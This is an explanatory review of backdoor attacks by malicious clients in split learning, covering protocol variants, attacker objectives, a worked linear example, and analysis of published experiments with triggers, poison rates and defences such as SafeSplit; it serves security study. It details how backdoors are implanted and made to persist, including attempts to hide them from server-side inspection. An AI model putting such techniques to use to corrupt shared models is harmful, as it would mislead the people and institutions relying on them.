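# Backdoors planted by malicious clients in split learning, and whether they work through other clients' models

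## What is split learning, and what is a backdoor in it?

Split learning is a way to train one neural network on data that several parties hold and do not want to pool. Each party, called a client, runs the first few layers on its own machine, and a server runs most of the rest. The clients send the server the output of their layers and keep the raw records. Gupta and Raskar (2018) proposed the method in *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents* for fields such as health care and finance, where one institution often has too few labelled examples to train a large network alone and may not be free to share them.

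The method also spares clients most of the computation. *Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018) compared it with federated learning, in which every client trains a full copy of the network and a server averages the copies. With 100 clients training an image classifier on CIFAR-10 (60,000 small photographs in ten classes), each client needed 0.1548 teraflops of computation under split learning and 29.4 under federated learning.

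A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a network. The network works normally until its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, and then it gives the answer the attacker chose. In split learning, the attacker can be one of the clients. The method is designed so that neither the server nor the other clients can inspect a client's training data, which also makes the attack hard to detect.

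### One training step

The cut layer is the place where the network divides. Before it lies the client model, $f_c$, and after it the server model, $f_s$; many papers say "bottom model" and "top model" instead. The output at the cut layer is the embedding, $z$, which some papers call "smashed data". In the simplest form of the protocol, vanilla split learning, a training step on an input $x$ with label $y$ runs as follows:

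1. The client computes $z = f_c(x)$ and sends $z$ to the server, together with $y$.
2. The server computes the prediction $\hat y = f_s(z)$ and the loss $L(\hat y, y)$, a number that grows with the error of the prediction.
3. The server works backwards from the loss through its own layers, finds how each of its weights contributed to the error, and adjusts them. At the cut layer this calculation leaves it with $\nabla_z L = \partial L / \partial z$, which gives the change in the loss for a small change in each number of the embedding.
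4. The server sends $\nabla_z L$ to the client. The client completes the calculation for its own weights $\theta_c$ by the chain rule, $\nabla_{\theta_c} L = (\partial z / \partial \theta_c)^{\top} \nabla_z L$, and adjusts them too.

The client gets back only the gradient at the cut layer, which is all it needs to update its own layers. The chain rule gives the same result whether one machine or two carry it out, so Gupta and Raskar argue that split training matches ordinary training exactly, given the same starting weights and data order. Their CIFAR-10 results are consistent with this, with the split network reaching 92.43% accuracy and the undivided one 92.45%.

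The equivalence also holds for bad data. If a client feeds in a batch of doctored images with false labels, the batch changes the server's weights just as it would in an undivided network, so splitting the network does not by itself filter the training data.

### The U-shaped form

Vanilla split learning protects the inputs but requires sharing the labels with the server, and in medicine the label may be the diagnosis. To avoid this, Gupta and Raskar put the network's last layers on the client too. The network then has three parts: a head $H$ on the client (another name for the client model), the server model $B$ in the middle, which papers on this form call the backbone, and a tail $T$, also on the client. The full network is $F(x) = T(B(H(x)))$.

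In each training step, the client and server now each send data twice. The client sends the head's output to the server, which runs its layers and returns the result. The client then finishes the prediction with the tail and computes the loss against labels that never leave its machine. Next, it calculates the tail's gradients and sends the server the gradient at the second cut. The server uses that gradient to update its own layers and returns the gradient at the first cut, which the client uses to update the head.

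In the U-shaped form, the server updates its weights using a gradient that a client computed from a loss the server cannot check. Rieger, Pegoraro and colleagues regard this form as the stronger threat because a malicious client can manipulate the loss in any way it likes. Their paper on defending the U-shaped form, *SafeSplit*, is from the NDSS security symposium of February 2025.

In their experiments, they divided ResNet-18, a common image classifier, into a head of 9,536 parameters, a server model of 11,166,976 and a tail of 5,130, so the server held 99.87% of the weights. The head is just the network's first convolution with its normalisation layer, and the tail is the final linear layer. The server's share depends on the architecture and where it is cut. When Rieger and colleagues split VGG11, an older design with large final layers, the tail alone had 4,199,946 of the 13,425,930 parameters,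 close to a third.

Papers disagree about whether clients have the labels in vanilla split learning. This matters when reading the attack papers, because an attacker who can write any label has a much easier job than one who cannot see the labels. In Gupta and Raskar's algorithm, the client has the labels and sends them along with the embedding. *Comparison of Privacy-Preserving Distributed Deep Learning Methods in Healthcare* (2020) likewise calls this the label-sharing configuration. Rieger and colleagues, however, place the earlier client-side attacks in a vanilla setting where clients have no access to labels.

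### Different samples or different features

When split learning involves more than one client, the data can be divided among them horizontally or vertically. Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning*, illustrate the horizontal division with hospitals that record the same kinds of facts about different patients. An example of the vertical division is a bank and an online shop that hold different facts about the same customers and want to build one credit-scoring model from both.

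In horizontal split learning, each sample belongs to one client and passes only through that client's model. The clients commonly train one after another. In Gupta and Raskar's version, each client starts by copying the model weights of the client that trained before it. In other versions, the clients average their models or keep them private.

Vertical split learning needs every client for every sample. Client $i$ holds part of the sample's features, $x^i$, computes an embedding $z^i = f_c^i(x^i)$ with its own client model, and sends it to the server. The server, which usually holds the labels, combines the embeddings, for instance by joining them end to end, and runs the server model on the result. It then returns to each client the gradient with respect to that client's embedding. Vepakomma and colleagues describe a radiology centre and a pathology laboratory working together on a diagnosis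 this way.

A malicious client in vertical split learning contributes to every prediction, during and after training, because the server model cannot run without that client's embedding. But in horizontal split learning, the attacker may have no part in the predictions another client makes with the finished network.

Papers use "split learning" to mean different arrangements. *SecureSplit* (Dou, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses it only for the vertical arrangement, in which the server holds the labels and clients train in parallel. Rieger and colleagues use it for a horizontal arrangement, in which clients train in sequence and keep their labels. A high success rate "against split learning" can therefore refer to either, and applying a result from one arrangement to the other requires an argument.

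### What the attacker optimises

Let $\tau(x)$ be the input $x$ with the trigger added, and $y_t$ the target label, the answer that the attacker wants. The attacker would like the whole network $f_\theta$ to minimise

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D} L\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{(x,y)\in D_p} L\big(f_\theta(\tau(x)),\, y_t\big)$$

where $D$ is clean data, $D_p$ the samples that receive the trigger, and $\lambda$ the weight on the second task. The first term keeps the network accurate on ordinary inputs, so that nobody notices anything. The second ties the trigger to the target label. The two tasks compete, since a photograph of a car and the same photograph with a small red rectangle must get different answers, but a large network can usually fit both.

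Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write the objective without $\lambda$. They assume an attacker who can only add samples to the training set, does not control the optimisation, and therefore adjusts the balance through the number of poisoned samples. A client in U-shaped split learning computes the loss itself, so it can choose $\lambda$ directly.

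*SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, defines the poison rate as the number of altered samples divided by the size of the training set. With several clients, the rate depends on whose data is counted. If ten clients hold equal amounts of data and one alters half of its samples, the poison rate is 50% for that client's data and 5% for all clients' data combined.

Attacks also differ in whether they change the labels. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) distinguishes dirty-label attacks, in which the attacker relabels the poisoned samples as $y_t$, from clean-label attacks, in which the original labels stay. In a clean-label attack, the network must learn the association from samples whose labels look right.

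The trigger can be something the attacker draws on the image, such as a rectangle, or a feature that already occurs in some photographs, called a semantic trigger. Rieger and colleagues used both kinds. With their semantic trigger, the backdoored network was meant to classify cars in front of a striped background as birds.

### Two measures, and why zero is the wrong baseline

Clean accuracy, which Rieger and colleagues call main task accuracy, is the share of inputs without the trigger that the network classifies correctly. The attacker wants it close to what the network would have reached without an attack, which need not be high. Rieger and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached 69.3% on CIFAR-10 without an attack, when trained by ten clients with somewhat different mixes of classes.

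Attack success rate (their "backdoor accuracy") is the share of triggered inputs that receive the target label. Guo and colleagues compute it over test samples from every class except the target:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\#\{(x,y) : y \neq y_t,\; f_\theta(\tau(x)) = y_t\}}{\#\{(x,y) : y \neq y_t\}}$$

The exclusion matters. A bird that the network classifies as a bird is no evidence of a backdoor whose target is "bird".

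A network that nobody has attacked can still have an attack success rate well above zero. Rieger and colleagues put a red rectangle on 9,000 CIFAR-10 test images, none of them birds, and ran them through a benign model. The model classified 946 of them as birds, an attack success rate of 10.5%. Some of an imperfect classifier's mistakes match the target label by chance, and the rectangle causes more mistakes by covering part of the object. The paper's counts imply that the model classified only about 45% of these images correctly.

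The counts also show how much the baseline depends on the target label. The benign model classified 217 of 1,000 aeroplanes as birds but only 11 of 1,000 cars. If the target label had been "car", the same model would have scored about 22% on the eight remaining classes. With the semantic trigger, the baseline was 0.0%, which is unsurprising because nothing covers the car and this model rarely classifies cars as birds.

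A 12% success rate for a rectangle could therefore occur without a backdoor, while the same rate for the striped background would be a real effect. The backdoor's effect is the difference between the raw success rate and the rate for a clean model tested with the same trigger and target label, so readers can't calculate it if a paper gives only the raw rate.

### What a malicious client controls

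The attacker fully controls its own machine. In the threat model of Rieger and colleagues, this covers its inputs and labels, the weights of its head and tail, the loss function, and the embeddings and gradients it sends to the server. The attacker can follow the protocol on poisoned data, or it can leave the data unchanged and alter the embeddings before sending them. *ProtoGuard-SL* (2026) calls these data-level and representation-level attacks and describes the second kind as stealthier.

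A malicious client's control over labels depends on the arrangement. Where clients send labels to the server, it can send false ones. In the U-shaped form it doesn't need to, because it computes the loss itself, using any labels it chooses, and passes on the resulting gradient. In vertical split learning the server has the labels and the attacker cannot change them, so the attacker has to find out which samples already have the target label. Dou and colleagues assume the attacker has a small labelled data set of its own for this purpose.

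A malicious client can't read or overwrite the server model's weights. It can only influence them indirectly, through the updates the server makes in response to the client's embeddings and gradients. In federated learning, an attacker can scale up all the weights it submits, which helps it mislead some defences. Rieger and colleagues point out that in split learning, an attacker can scale only the weights of the head and the tail. They also tested attackers who know the server's weights, but they treat this as a stress test beyond their threat model and suggest that a real attacker might approximate the weights by training a copy.

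The attacker also does not see or alter other clients' data. Most papers also limit the attacker's share of the clients or the data. Rieger and colleagues assume that fewer than half of the clients are malicious, and Dou and colleagues assume that most of the training data is benign. Both assumptions are plausible, but they are also convenient, since both defences treat whatever departs from the majority as suspect.

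In the horizontal case, the attacker does not run the other clients' layers either. When a victim feeds in an image containing the trigger, the server model receives only the embedding that the victim's own client model makes from it.

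## Why must the backdoor work through client models the attacker does not hold?

In their review of earlier attacks, Rieger and colleagues say that a malicious client in horizontal split learning must both corrupt the server model and make the backdoor persist in the parts of the network that victim clients hold. They name two techniques for this. One is an auxiliary model, an extra network that the attacker uses only in training to push triggered and clean samples apart in the embedding space. The other is a trigger vector, which the attacker places in its own embedding instead of in the raw input.

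A client without access to the labels also has more trouble constructing poisoned samples, according to the survey *Oops!... They Stole it Again* (2025). This makes it harder to get the backdoor into the network. Whether the backdoor then persists, meaning that it fires for another client, depends mostly on where the victim's client model comes from.

### The condition

Let $f_{\text{att}}$ be the attacker's client model and $f_{\text{vic}}$ a victim's. During training, the attacker sends triggered samples through its own layers, and the server model adjusts until

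$$f_s\big(f_{\text{att}}(\tau(x))\big) = y_t.$$

For the backdoor to work on the victim's inputs, a different equation has to hold:

$$f_s\big(f_{\text{vic}}(\tau(x))\big) = y_t.$$

In the U-shaped form the victim also runs the tail, so the requirement becomes $T_{\text{vic}}(B(H_{\text{vic}}(\tau(x)))) = y_t$.

The attacker and the victim share the server model but use different client layers, so a backdoor that works through the attacker's layers may not work through the victim's. Clean training makes the victim's network accurate on clean data, but that data contains no triggers, so the training doesn't establish how the victim's layers will process a trigger.

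Tajalli, Ersoy and Picek (2023), in *On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning*, give a stricter version of the condition. They studied a malicious server with honest clients, but the victim's layers pose the same problem in that setting. They say an honest client's embedding of a triggered input must approximately equal the one a poisoned client would produce, and they consider the probability of this happening by chance negligible.

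Approximate equality is sufficient but not necessary, because the server model assigns the target label to a whole region of embeddings and the victim's embedding only has to land in that region. This may partly explain why the attack could succeed on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, through clients that had never seen the trigger, although it mostly failed on harder images.

Two client models can also encode the same information in different places. Gupta and Raskar prove that a fully connected layer with $N$ outputs has at least $N!$ functionally equivalent arrangements, because one can reorder its outputs without changing what the network computes. They use this to argue that the server can't easily work out a client's weights. These equivalent arrangements are also a problem for an attacker, who might train the server to give the target label whenever the seventh number in the embedding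 is large. In a client model that started from different random weights, the seventh number may have nothing to do with the trigger.

### Where the victim's client model comes from

In relay training, the victim inherits its client model. Rieger and colleagues write that each client starts from a different "base model", which could suggest that every client starts from its own random weights. They mean the weights that the client's predecessor left behind. *Convergence Analysis of Sequential Split Learning on Heterogeneous Data* (2023) gives the rule explicitly. If $\theta_m$ denotes the client-model weights of the $m$-th client in a round, then

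$$\theta_m^{\text{start}} = \theta_{m-1}^{\text{end}} \quad \text{for } m > 1,$$

and the first client of a round starts from the weights that the last client of the previous round left. Only the very first client in the whole process starts at random. The base models differ from one another because the weights keep changing as they go round. Sheybani, Rieger and colleagues (2025), in *ZORRO*, a later defence by an overlapping group of researchers, accordingly say that each client trains from a different "checkpoint", meaning a saved state of the model.

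Relay training also omits the averaging used in federated learning, as Thapa, Chamikara and colleagues (2020) note in *SplitFed*. The client that trains directly after the attacker therefore starts with an exact copy of the attacker's client model, unless a defence such as SafeSplit reverts it to an older one. When training ends, all clients receive the last client's weights and use them for their predictions, according to *Split Learning without Local Weight Sharing To Enhance Client-side Data Privacy* (Pham, Phan and colleagues, 2022). A victim's client model then differs from the attacker's only because of the training that other clients did after the attacker's last turn.

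Gupta and Raskar prove that their equivalence between split and ordinary training also holds for a relay of clients. So when clients inherit each other's models, a backdoor persists if an ordinary network would keep it while continuing to train on clean data. The "additional challenge" that Rieger and colleagues describe applies in general, but in the relay system they study, the protocol passes the attacker's layers to the victim. They recognise this elsewhere in the paper, warning that clients who train from a poisoned base model are likely to end up with the backdoor too.

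Split federated learning replaces the relay with averaging. In Thapa and colleagues' design, all clients start a round with the same client model and train in parallel. A separate "fed server" then averages their client models, weighting each by the client's number of samples, and sends the result back to all clients. *Security Analysis of SplitFed Learning* (2022) stresses that clients don't pass model updates to one another. A victim receives an average that includes the attacker's client model, never that model on its own.

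Clients can also keep their models private. In Pham and colleagues' scheme, $N$ clients train $N$ separate client models with one shared server model, and each client makes predictions with its own. This protects privacy because a client that knows another client's weights can collude with the server to reconstruct the other client's data. Pham and colleagues report that private client models reduce this leakage by up to 50%. When client models are private, an attacker can affect a victim's predictions only through the server model and the gradients it returns.

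Private client models can be less accurate than averaged ones when clients hold very different data. In *SLPerf*, a benchmark of split learning variants, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023) divided CIFAR-10 unevenly by class. Clients that trained in parallel without averaging their models reached 64.8% accuracy, compared with 77.8% for split federated learning, which averages them. With evenly mixed data, both reached about 91%. An operator whose clients hold uneven data therefore has a reason to prefer averaging, regardless of its effect on backdoors.

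You can't always tell from a system's name which arrangement it uses. In the parallel scheme Zhou and colleagues describe, each client receives its own gradient and nothing from the other clients, but in the one Pham and colleagues describe, the clients average their gradients at every step and so keep identical models.

*P3SL* (2025), a system for devices of unequal capacity, is harder to classify. Its clients upload their client models for averaging at regular intervals, but the server doesn't send the average back, so each client's own layers stay private. However, the averaging changes early layers in the server's copy of the network, and clients choose their own cut layers. If an attacker runs three layers and a victim runs one, the victim's embedding seems to pass through the server's second and third layers, which the attacker's upload has influenced.

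In vertical split learning, the condition itself changes, because the attacker supplies one of the embeddings behind every prediction. Let $z^*$ be the attacker's triggered embedding and $x^{\text{vic}}$ the victim's share of the features. With two clients, the attacker needs

$$f_s\big(f_{\text{vic}}(x^{\text{vic}}),\, z^*\big) = y_t.$$

In vertical split learning, the victim's client model still processes an input, but that input is clean, so no trigger has to survive it. The two papers that Rieger and colleagues cite for trigger vectors, both from 2023, describe attacks on this arrangement, so they are weak evidence that a trigger vector can overcome the persistence problem in horizontal split learning. A horizontal attacker can put a trigger into its own embeddings during training, but it sends no embedding when the victim later makes a prediction.

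### A linear example

A network with a handful of weights is enough to show how the arrangements differ. Let the input be a pair $(u, v)$. The class signal $u$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and $v$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't. The server receives an embedding $(z_1, z_2)$, computes the score

$$s = z_1 + 3z_2,$$

and gives the target label when $s > 0$. The attacker's client model passes the input on unchanged as $(u, v)$. Without the trigger, the score is $u$, and the network classifies every input correctly. An input with $u = -1$ and the trigger scores $-1 + 3 = +2$, so it receives the target label although it belongs to the other class.

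A victim's client model sends $(u, wv)$, where $w$ measures how strongly it passes the trigger on. The victim's clean data can't change $w$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_2} \cdot v,$$

and $v = 0$ for every clean sample. The server may return a large gradient for $z_2$, but the client multiplies it by zero. Tajalli and colleagues make the corresponding point about real layers: the gradient for a weight depends on the input to that weight's layer as well as on what comes back from the server. A malicious server without access to the inputs therefore has difficulty steering a client's weights towards a trigger.

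For $u = -1$ and $v = 1$, the victim's score is $-1 + 3w$, so the backdoor fires when $w$ exceeds one third. The table gives the result for each arrangement. In the averaged case, ten clients hold equal amounts of data, and two of them are malicious and reset their own $w$ to 1 in every round.

| Arrangement | $w$ | Embedding at the server | Score | Target label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 0.1 | $(-1,\ 0.1)$ | $-0.7$ | No |
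| Inherited | 1 | $(-1,\ 1)$ | $+2$ | Yes |
| Averaged, at the start | 0.1 | $(-1,\ 0.1)$ | $-0.7$ | No |
| Averaged, after one round | 0.28 | $(-1,\ 0.28)$ | $-0.16$ | No |
| Averaged, after two rounds | 0.424 | $(-1,\ 0.424)$ | $+0.27$ | Yes |
| Vertical | Not used | $(-1,\ 1)$ | $+2$ | Yes |

The private victim's $w = 0.1$ is left over from its random starting weights. The backdoor fails only because the server's weight on $z_2$ is 3. If that weight were 11, the victim would score $-1 + 1.1 = +0.1$ and the backdoor would fire. The attacker could encourage a larger weight by making its own client model pass the trigger on weakly. If that model sent $(u, 0.05v)$, the attacker's triggered samples would get the target label only once the server's weight on $z_2$ exceeded 20, and the victim would then score above $+1$.

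This works only if the victim's $w$ is positive. Random starting weights are usually as likely to be negative as positive, and with $w = -0.1$ a more sensitive server moves triggered inputs further from the target label. When client models are private, the attacker therefore needs either luck or information about how the victim encodes the trigger.

The attacker can't tell from good clean accuracy whether the backdoor works through another client's model. Suppose a private client model sends the two numbers in the opposite order, as $(v, u)$. Clean inputs then score $+3$ or $-3$, and the server classifies them all correctly, as it does with the attacker's client model. But a triggered input with $u = -1$ scores $1 - 3 = -2$, so the backdoor fails.

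With averaging, each round replaces $w$ by $0.8w + 0.2$, since eight benign clients leave it alone and two malicious ones set it to 1. After $t$ rounds,

$$w_t = 1 - 0.9 \times 0.8^t,$$

which approaches 1. A single malicious client among the ten would reach the same limit more slowly, with $w$ at 0.19, 0.271 and 0.344, so the backdoor would fire after the third averaging instead of the second. In this example, then, the number of malicious clients affects how long the attack takes but not whether it eventually works.

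The attackers have to keep going until $w$ passes one third. If they stop after one round, $w$ stays at 0.28 and the backdoor never fires. They can stop after two rounds and the backdoor will keep firing, because nothing in the benign clients' data reduces $w$. The weighting by sample size also matters. If each malicious client held twice as much data as each benign one, the two together would have a third of the total weight, $w$ would reach 0.4 after one round, and the backdoor would fire with a score of $+0.2$.

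In the vertical case, the victim holds $u$ and sends $z_1$, while the attacker sends $z_2 = 1$ itself, so $w$ plays no part. A vertical attacker's trigger doesn't need to pass through the victim's layers, but it must outweigh the evidence that comes from them. If the victim's client model sent $4u$ instead of $u$, the score would be $-4 + 3 = -1$ and the trigger would fail.

### What the example leaves out

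In the example, the trigger has its own input, which is always zero in clean data. Photographs have no such input. Clean images show sky or fur where the attacker draws a red rectangle, so the weights that respond to the rectangle also respond to ordinary content, and clean training changes them. This may weaken the response to the trigger if that response causes mistakes on clean images, or strengthen it if the same weights help to recognise an object. An inherited backdoor can therefore fade, which cannot happen in the example.

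Many training setups also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, even when the data give it no gradient. Suppose this reduces $w$ by 10% during each benign client's turn, while the server's weights stay fixed. In a relay, $w$ would fall from 1 to 0.349 after ten benign clients and to 0.314 after the eleventh, when the backdoor would stop working. An attacker who gets another turn before then can restore $w$. In the averaged case, the two malicious clients would still push $w$ past one third in the second round, but $w$ would level off at about 0.71 instead of approaching 1, and it would decay once they stopped.

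In practice, the server model keeps changing. If $k$ is its weight on $z_2$, the backdoor fires when $kw > 1$, so an inherited $w$ of 1 stops working once later training pushes $k$ below 1. Tajalli and colleagues call this the cancellation effect of round-robin training and consider it the main challenge for a malicious client. Pham and colleagues describe a related problem with private client models. Training by clients who join late changes the server model and can damage what it learned with existing clients. The same drift could remove a backdoor, though it would also reduce the existing clients' clean accuracy.

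Finally, the example assumes that nothing in a benign client's training makes its model pass the trigger on. That may be wrong for triggers that resemble features every client learns. Tajalli and colleagues suspect that convolutional layers preserve some triggers even without such learning, because these layers slide small filters across the image and a pattern in the input tends to leave a pattern in the output. They offer this as an explanation for their success on MNIST. In the example, a private client might then start with $w = 0.5$ instead of 0.1. The score would be $+0.5$, and the backdoor would fire although the victim had never received any weights from the attacker.

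The striped background that Rieger and colleagues used as a semantic trigger might benefit in this way, since the early layers of image networks commonly respond to edges. But when a trigger is made of common features, those features also occur in other clients' correctly labeled clean images, so benign training is more likely to weaken the server's association between them and the target label.

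## What happens when each client inherits the previous client's model?

In relay training, victims inherit the attacker's layers, but the backdoor still has to survive later training by honest clients. Most of the evidence on this comes from Rieger and colleagues, who ran their attacks with and without SafeSplit.

### The two triggers

Ten clients, two of them malicious, train in a fixed order, and each hands its head and tail to the next. Plots of the attacked runs cover 500 turns, or 50 per client. On CIFAR-10, each client draws 80% of its images from all ten classes and 20% from one randomly chosen class, its main label.

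The pixel trigger is a rectangle, red on colour images and white on greyscale ones. A malicious client draws it on some of its training images and gives those images the target label.

For the semantic trigger, the malicious client relabels its photographs of cars in front of a striped background as birds, without editing the images. Any later photograph of this kind should set off the backdoor, even if the photographer knows nothing about it. The drawback for the attacker is that honest clients, who have no images with the rectangle, may own a few correctly labeled photographs of such cars, although Rieger and colleagues call the number negligible.

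### Success without a defence

| Data set | Trigger | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Rectangle | 100.0% | 66.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Striped background | 59.3% | 66.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | Rectangle | 93.3% | 76.8% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Rectangle | 86.2% | 98.7% |
| FMNIST (items of clothing) | Rectangle | 79.8% | 83.0% |
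| GTSRB (traffic signs, 43 classes) | Rectangle | 30.0% | 58.0% |

Chance errors can't account for these rates. Even the 30.0% on traffic signs seems to be mostly a real effect, since the success rate was only 0.6% with the defence on. The conference slides of Rieger and colleagues give only the 59.3% for CIFAR-10 but illustrate the attack with a pixel trigger, so a reader could easily mistake 59.3% for the pixel result, which was 100%.

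Sheybani and colleagues repeated the pixel attack in the same kind of relay, again with two malicious clients out of ten. Without a defence, it succeeded on 93.3% of triggered CIFAR-10 images, compared with 3.7% for a clean network. On a second computer with the same settings, the rate was 80.4%. Both success rates are averages of three runs, and the researchers attribute the differences between the machines to software versions that produced different random numbers. If software versions alone can change the result by 13 points, a gap of a few points between two attacks is little evidence that one works better.

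A high success rate also doesn't make an attack practical. In the MNIST runs of Sheybani and colleagues, the backdoor succeeded 100% of the time, but clean accuracy fell from 99.3% to 67.7%. On a table of forest data, with an elevation above 3,500 as the trigger and "aspen" as the target label, the attack succeeded 87.4% of the time and cut clean accuracy from 99.8% to 45.4%. An operator would notice drops that large. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell by about four points, which is easier to overlook.

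Rieger and colleagues tested the semantic trigger on four networks, all with CIFAR-10:

| Network | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 59.3% | 69.3% | 66.6% |
| Simple CNN | 78.0% | 64.1% | 62.7% |
| GoogLeNet | 16.7% | 63.5% | 57.9% |
| VGG11 | 76.7% | 47.6% | 49.7% |

Without an attack, all four scored 0.0% on the striped cars, so even GoogLeNet's 16.7% is a backdoor effect. Rieger and colleagues don't explain why it is so low. GoogLeNet can learn a backdoor in a relay, because Sheybani and colleagues reached 98.6% on it with the rectangle. But they also cut the network in a different place, giving the client a head of 9,536 parameters instead of 124,736, so either the trigger or the cut could explain the difference. Similarly, the low figure for traffic signs came from MicronNet, a very small network on which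 the rectangle worked 99.5% of the time with CIFAR-10 images.

The semantic figures also seem to be based on few test images. Rieger and colleagues report twelve different success rates for undefended semantic attacks, and each matches a multiple of 1/150 after rounding. This suggests 150 test images, or perhaps three runs with 50 each. If so, one image changes the rate by two thirds of a percentage point, and a rate near 60% has a standard error of about four points.

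### What honest training undoes

A malicious client can choose how much of its own data to poison. Poisoning more doesn't always make the attack more effective, as the semantic attack on ResNet-18 shows. The second column assumes that all ten clients hold equal amounts of data.

| Poison rate, each malicious client's data | Poison rate, all data | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
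| 25% | 5% | 85.3% | 68.4% |
| 50% | 10% | 88.7% | 67.9% |
| 75% | 15% | 59.3% | 66.6% |
| 100% | 20% | 24.0% | 51.0% |

The 75% row matches the standard semantic result, so the same attacker could have done much better than the often-quoted 59.3% by using less poison. The difference between 25% and 50% is about five test images and may be noise, but the decline beyond 50% is too large to be noise.

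Rieger and colleagues tentatively suggest that, at high poison rates, the target label dominates the malicious client's data, the network overfits to that label, and honest clients can easily reverse the resulting changes.

The extreme case makes this explanation plausible. If every sample in a client's data has the label "bird", the network can fit them all by always outputting "bird", without learning about stripes. But that output is wrong for most of the honest clients' images, so training on those images strongly counteracts it. If the client keeps half its samples clean, the network has to learn to tell striped cars from other cars. This is a narrower change, and few honest images counteract it. The drop in clean accuracy to 51.0% also fits the explanation, since it suggests that honest clients had not finished repairing the damage when training ended. A plot of the success rate after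 each honest client's turn would test the explanation directly, but the paper doesn't include one.

The decline at a 75% poison rate doesn't appear with the rectangle. Sheybani and colleagues measured 78% and 81% at poison rates of 25% and 50%, and their standard attack reached 80.4% at a rate of 75%. They give no undefended figure for 100%. The overfitting problem may therefore start at a higher poison rate when honest data contain no trace of the trigger.

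Two further attacks support the idea that honest clients mostly undo what their own data contradict. In one, Rieger and colleagues tried to make the network swap two classes, labelling every car a bird and every bird a car. The swap worked for only 22.7% of the images, averaged over all pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, compared with 3.4% in a clean network. They point out that honest clients have many correctly labelled images from both classes.

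The other attack, which Sheybani and colleagues adapted from federated learning, labels photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. They made sure that no honest client had such photographs, and the attack succeeded 95% of the time. Like the striped background, the airline's livery is already in the photographs, so the attacker doesn't have to add it. However, this attack also used a stronger optimisation method, so the lack of such photographs among honest clients may not explain its whole advantage.

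Uneven data also weakened the backdoor. When clients drew only 60% of their images from all classes, the success rate fell from 59.3% to 44.7% for the semantic attack and from 80.4% to 66.2% for the rectangle. Clean accuracy also fell in both cases. This is probably because training on each client's data pulls the network towards that client's main label and overwrites more of what the network learned from the others, including the backdoor.

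### Where the backdoor resides

SafeSplit inspects only the server model, so an attacker might try to put the whole backdoor in the tail, where the server can't see it. Rieger and colleagues tested this with malicious clients that alternated between clean batches and batches that included poisoned samples. For the poisoned batches, the clients used the server to compute predictions as usual, but then applied the gradients only to the tail and sent none back to the server. The head and the server model therefore learned only from clean data.

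The attack success rate was 0%, even without a defence. A clean network would usually misclassify a few images containing the rectangle as the target class, so this result is probably for the semantic trigger.

The attack might fail because of ResNet-18's structure. Its tail is a single linear layer that turns 512 numbers into ten class scores. If the earlier layers have learned only from clean data, they may produce almost the same 512 numbers for a car with stripes behind it as for any other car. The tail then can't classify the striped car as a bird without also classifying other cars as birds. Honest clients also retrain the tail on their own cars after every attack.

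Rieger and colleagues conclude that an attacker must change the server model to implant a backdoor. Their experiment supports only the narrower claim that training the tail alone wasn't enough in the case they tried. Training a larger tail, such as the one in their version of VGG11, might work better. The experiment also can't show how much of the backdoor is in the head and how much is in the server model, because no attack trained only one of them. They tested the server with two, three and four of ResNet-18's blocks of layers, but they report the attack's success only with the defence on.

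The division hardly matters to a victim that inherits the previous client's model, but it would matter a great deal to a victim with its own head.

### How soon after the attack?

Rieger and colleagues define the success rate as a property of "the model" and give no separate rates for individual victims. Their algorithm ends with one head, one server model and one tail. If all clients use these final weights, they have the same network and one rate is enough. A client that kept the head and tail from its own last turn would have a different network, and its success rate could differ.

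They don't state how many honest turns came between the last poisoned turn and the measurement. The fixed order sets a limit, though. If both malicious clients poison their data in every round, at most eight honest turns can follow the last attack. With $m$ malicious clients at random positions among $N$, the average number is

$$\frac{N-m}{m+1},$$

which is about 2.7 for two in ten. In a fifth of the possible orders, a malicious client trains last and no honest turn follows at all.

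Sheybani and colleagues, who did place the malicious clients at random, tested up to 1,000 clients and still found high success rates without a defence. This is a much weaker test of persistence than it sounds, because they kept the malicious share at 20%. The average number of honest turns after the last attack therefore rose only to about four, and each of those turns involved less data.

Rieger and colleagues varied the malicious share between 10% and 40% and found the semantic attack less effective at low shares. One malicious client in ten does half as much poisoned training as two, and by the same formula, the backdoor must also survive an average of 4.5 honest turns instead of 2.7. With four malicious clients, the average is 1.2. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of less poisoned training from the effect of more honest turns. Sheybani and colleagues used the rectangle and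 found consistently high success at every malicious share they tested.

These experiments therefore measure a backdoor that attackers keep renewing until shortly before training ends. They provide little evidence about an attacker who takes part for a while and then leaves.

### If the attacker leaves

Federated learning researchers have studied this case for longer. *Chameleon* (2023) describes how backdoors fade once the attacker is gone and no more poisoned images arrive. Honest clients' images with the target label can slow this fading because they reintroduce some of what the backdoor relies on, so the paper's attack makes its poisoned images resemble them.

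*On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) describes attacks that began after about 1,000 rounds, when the network was close to its final accuracy. Training continued for 4,000 rounds after the attacks ended to see what remained of the backdoor. A higher learning rate for honest clients, meaning larger weight changes at each step, made the backdoor considerably easier to remove. A relay experiment could use the same design, although its results might differ because a relay doesn't average the clients' models.

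The closest work to a relay experiment is *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, a July 2026 preprint by Seddik, Souihi and colleagues. In the experiment, 100 participants updated one ResNet-18 in turn, and the network's owner chose each next participant at random. Participants trained the whole network rather than part of it, and each turn was a single step on one batch of images. The trigger was a 3×3-pixel patch that made the network classify dogs as birds.

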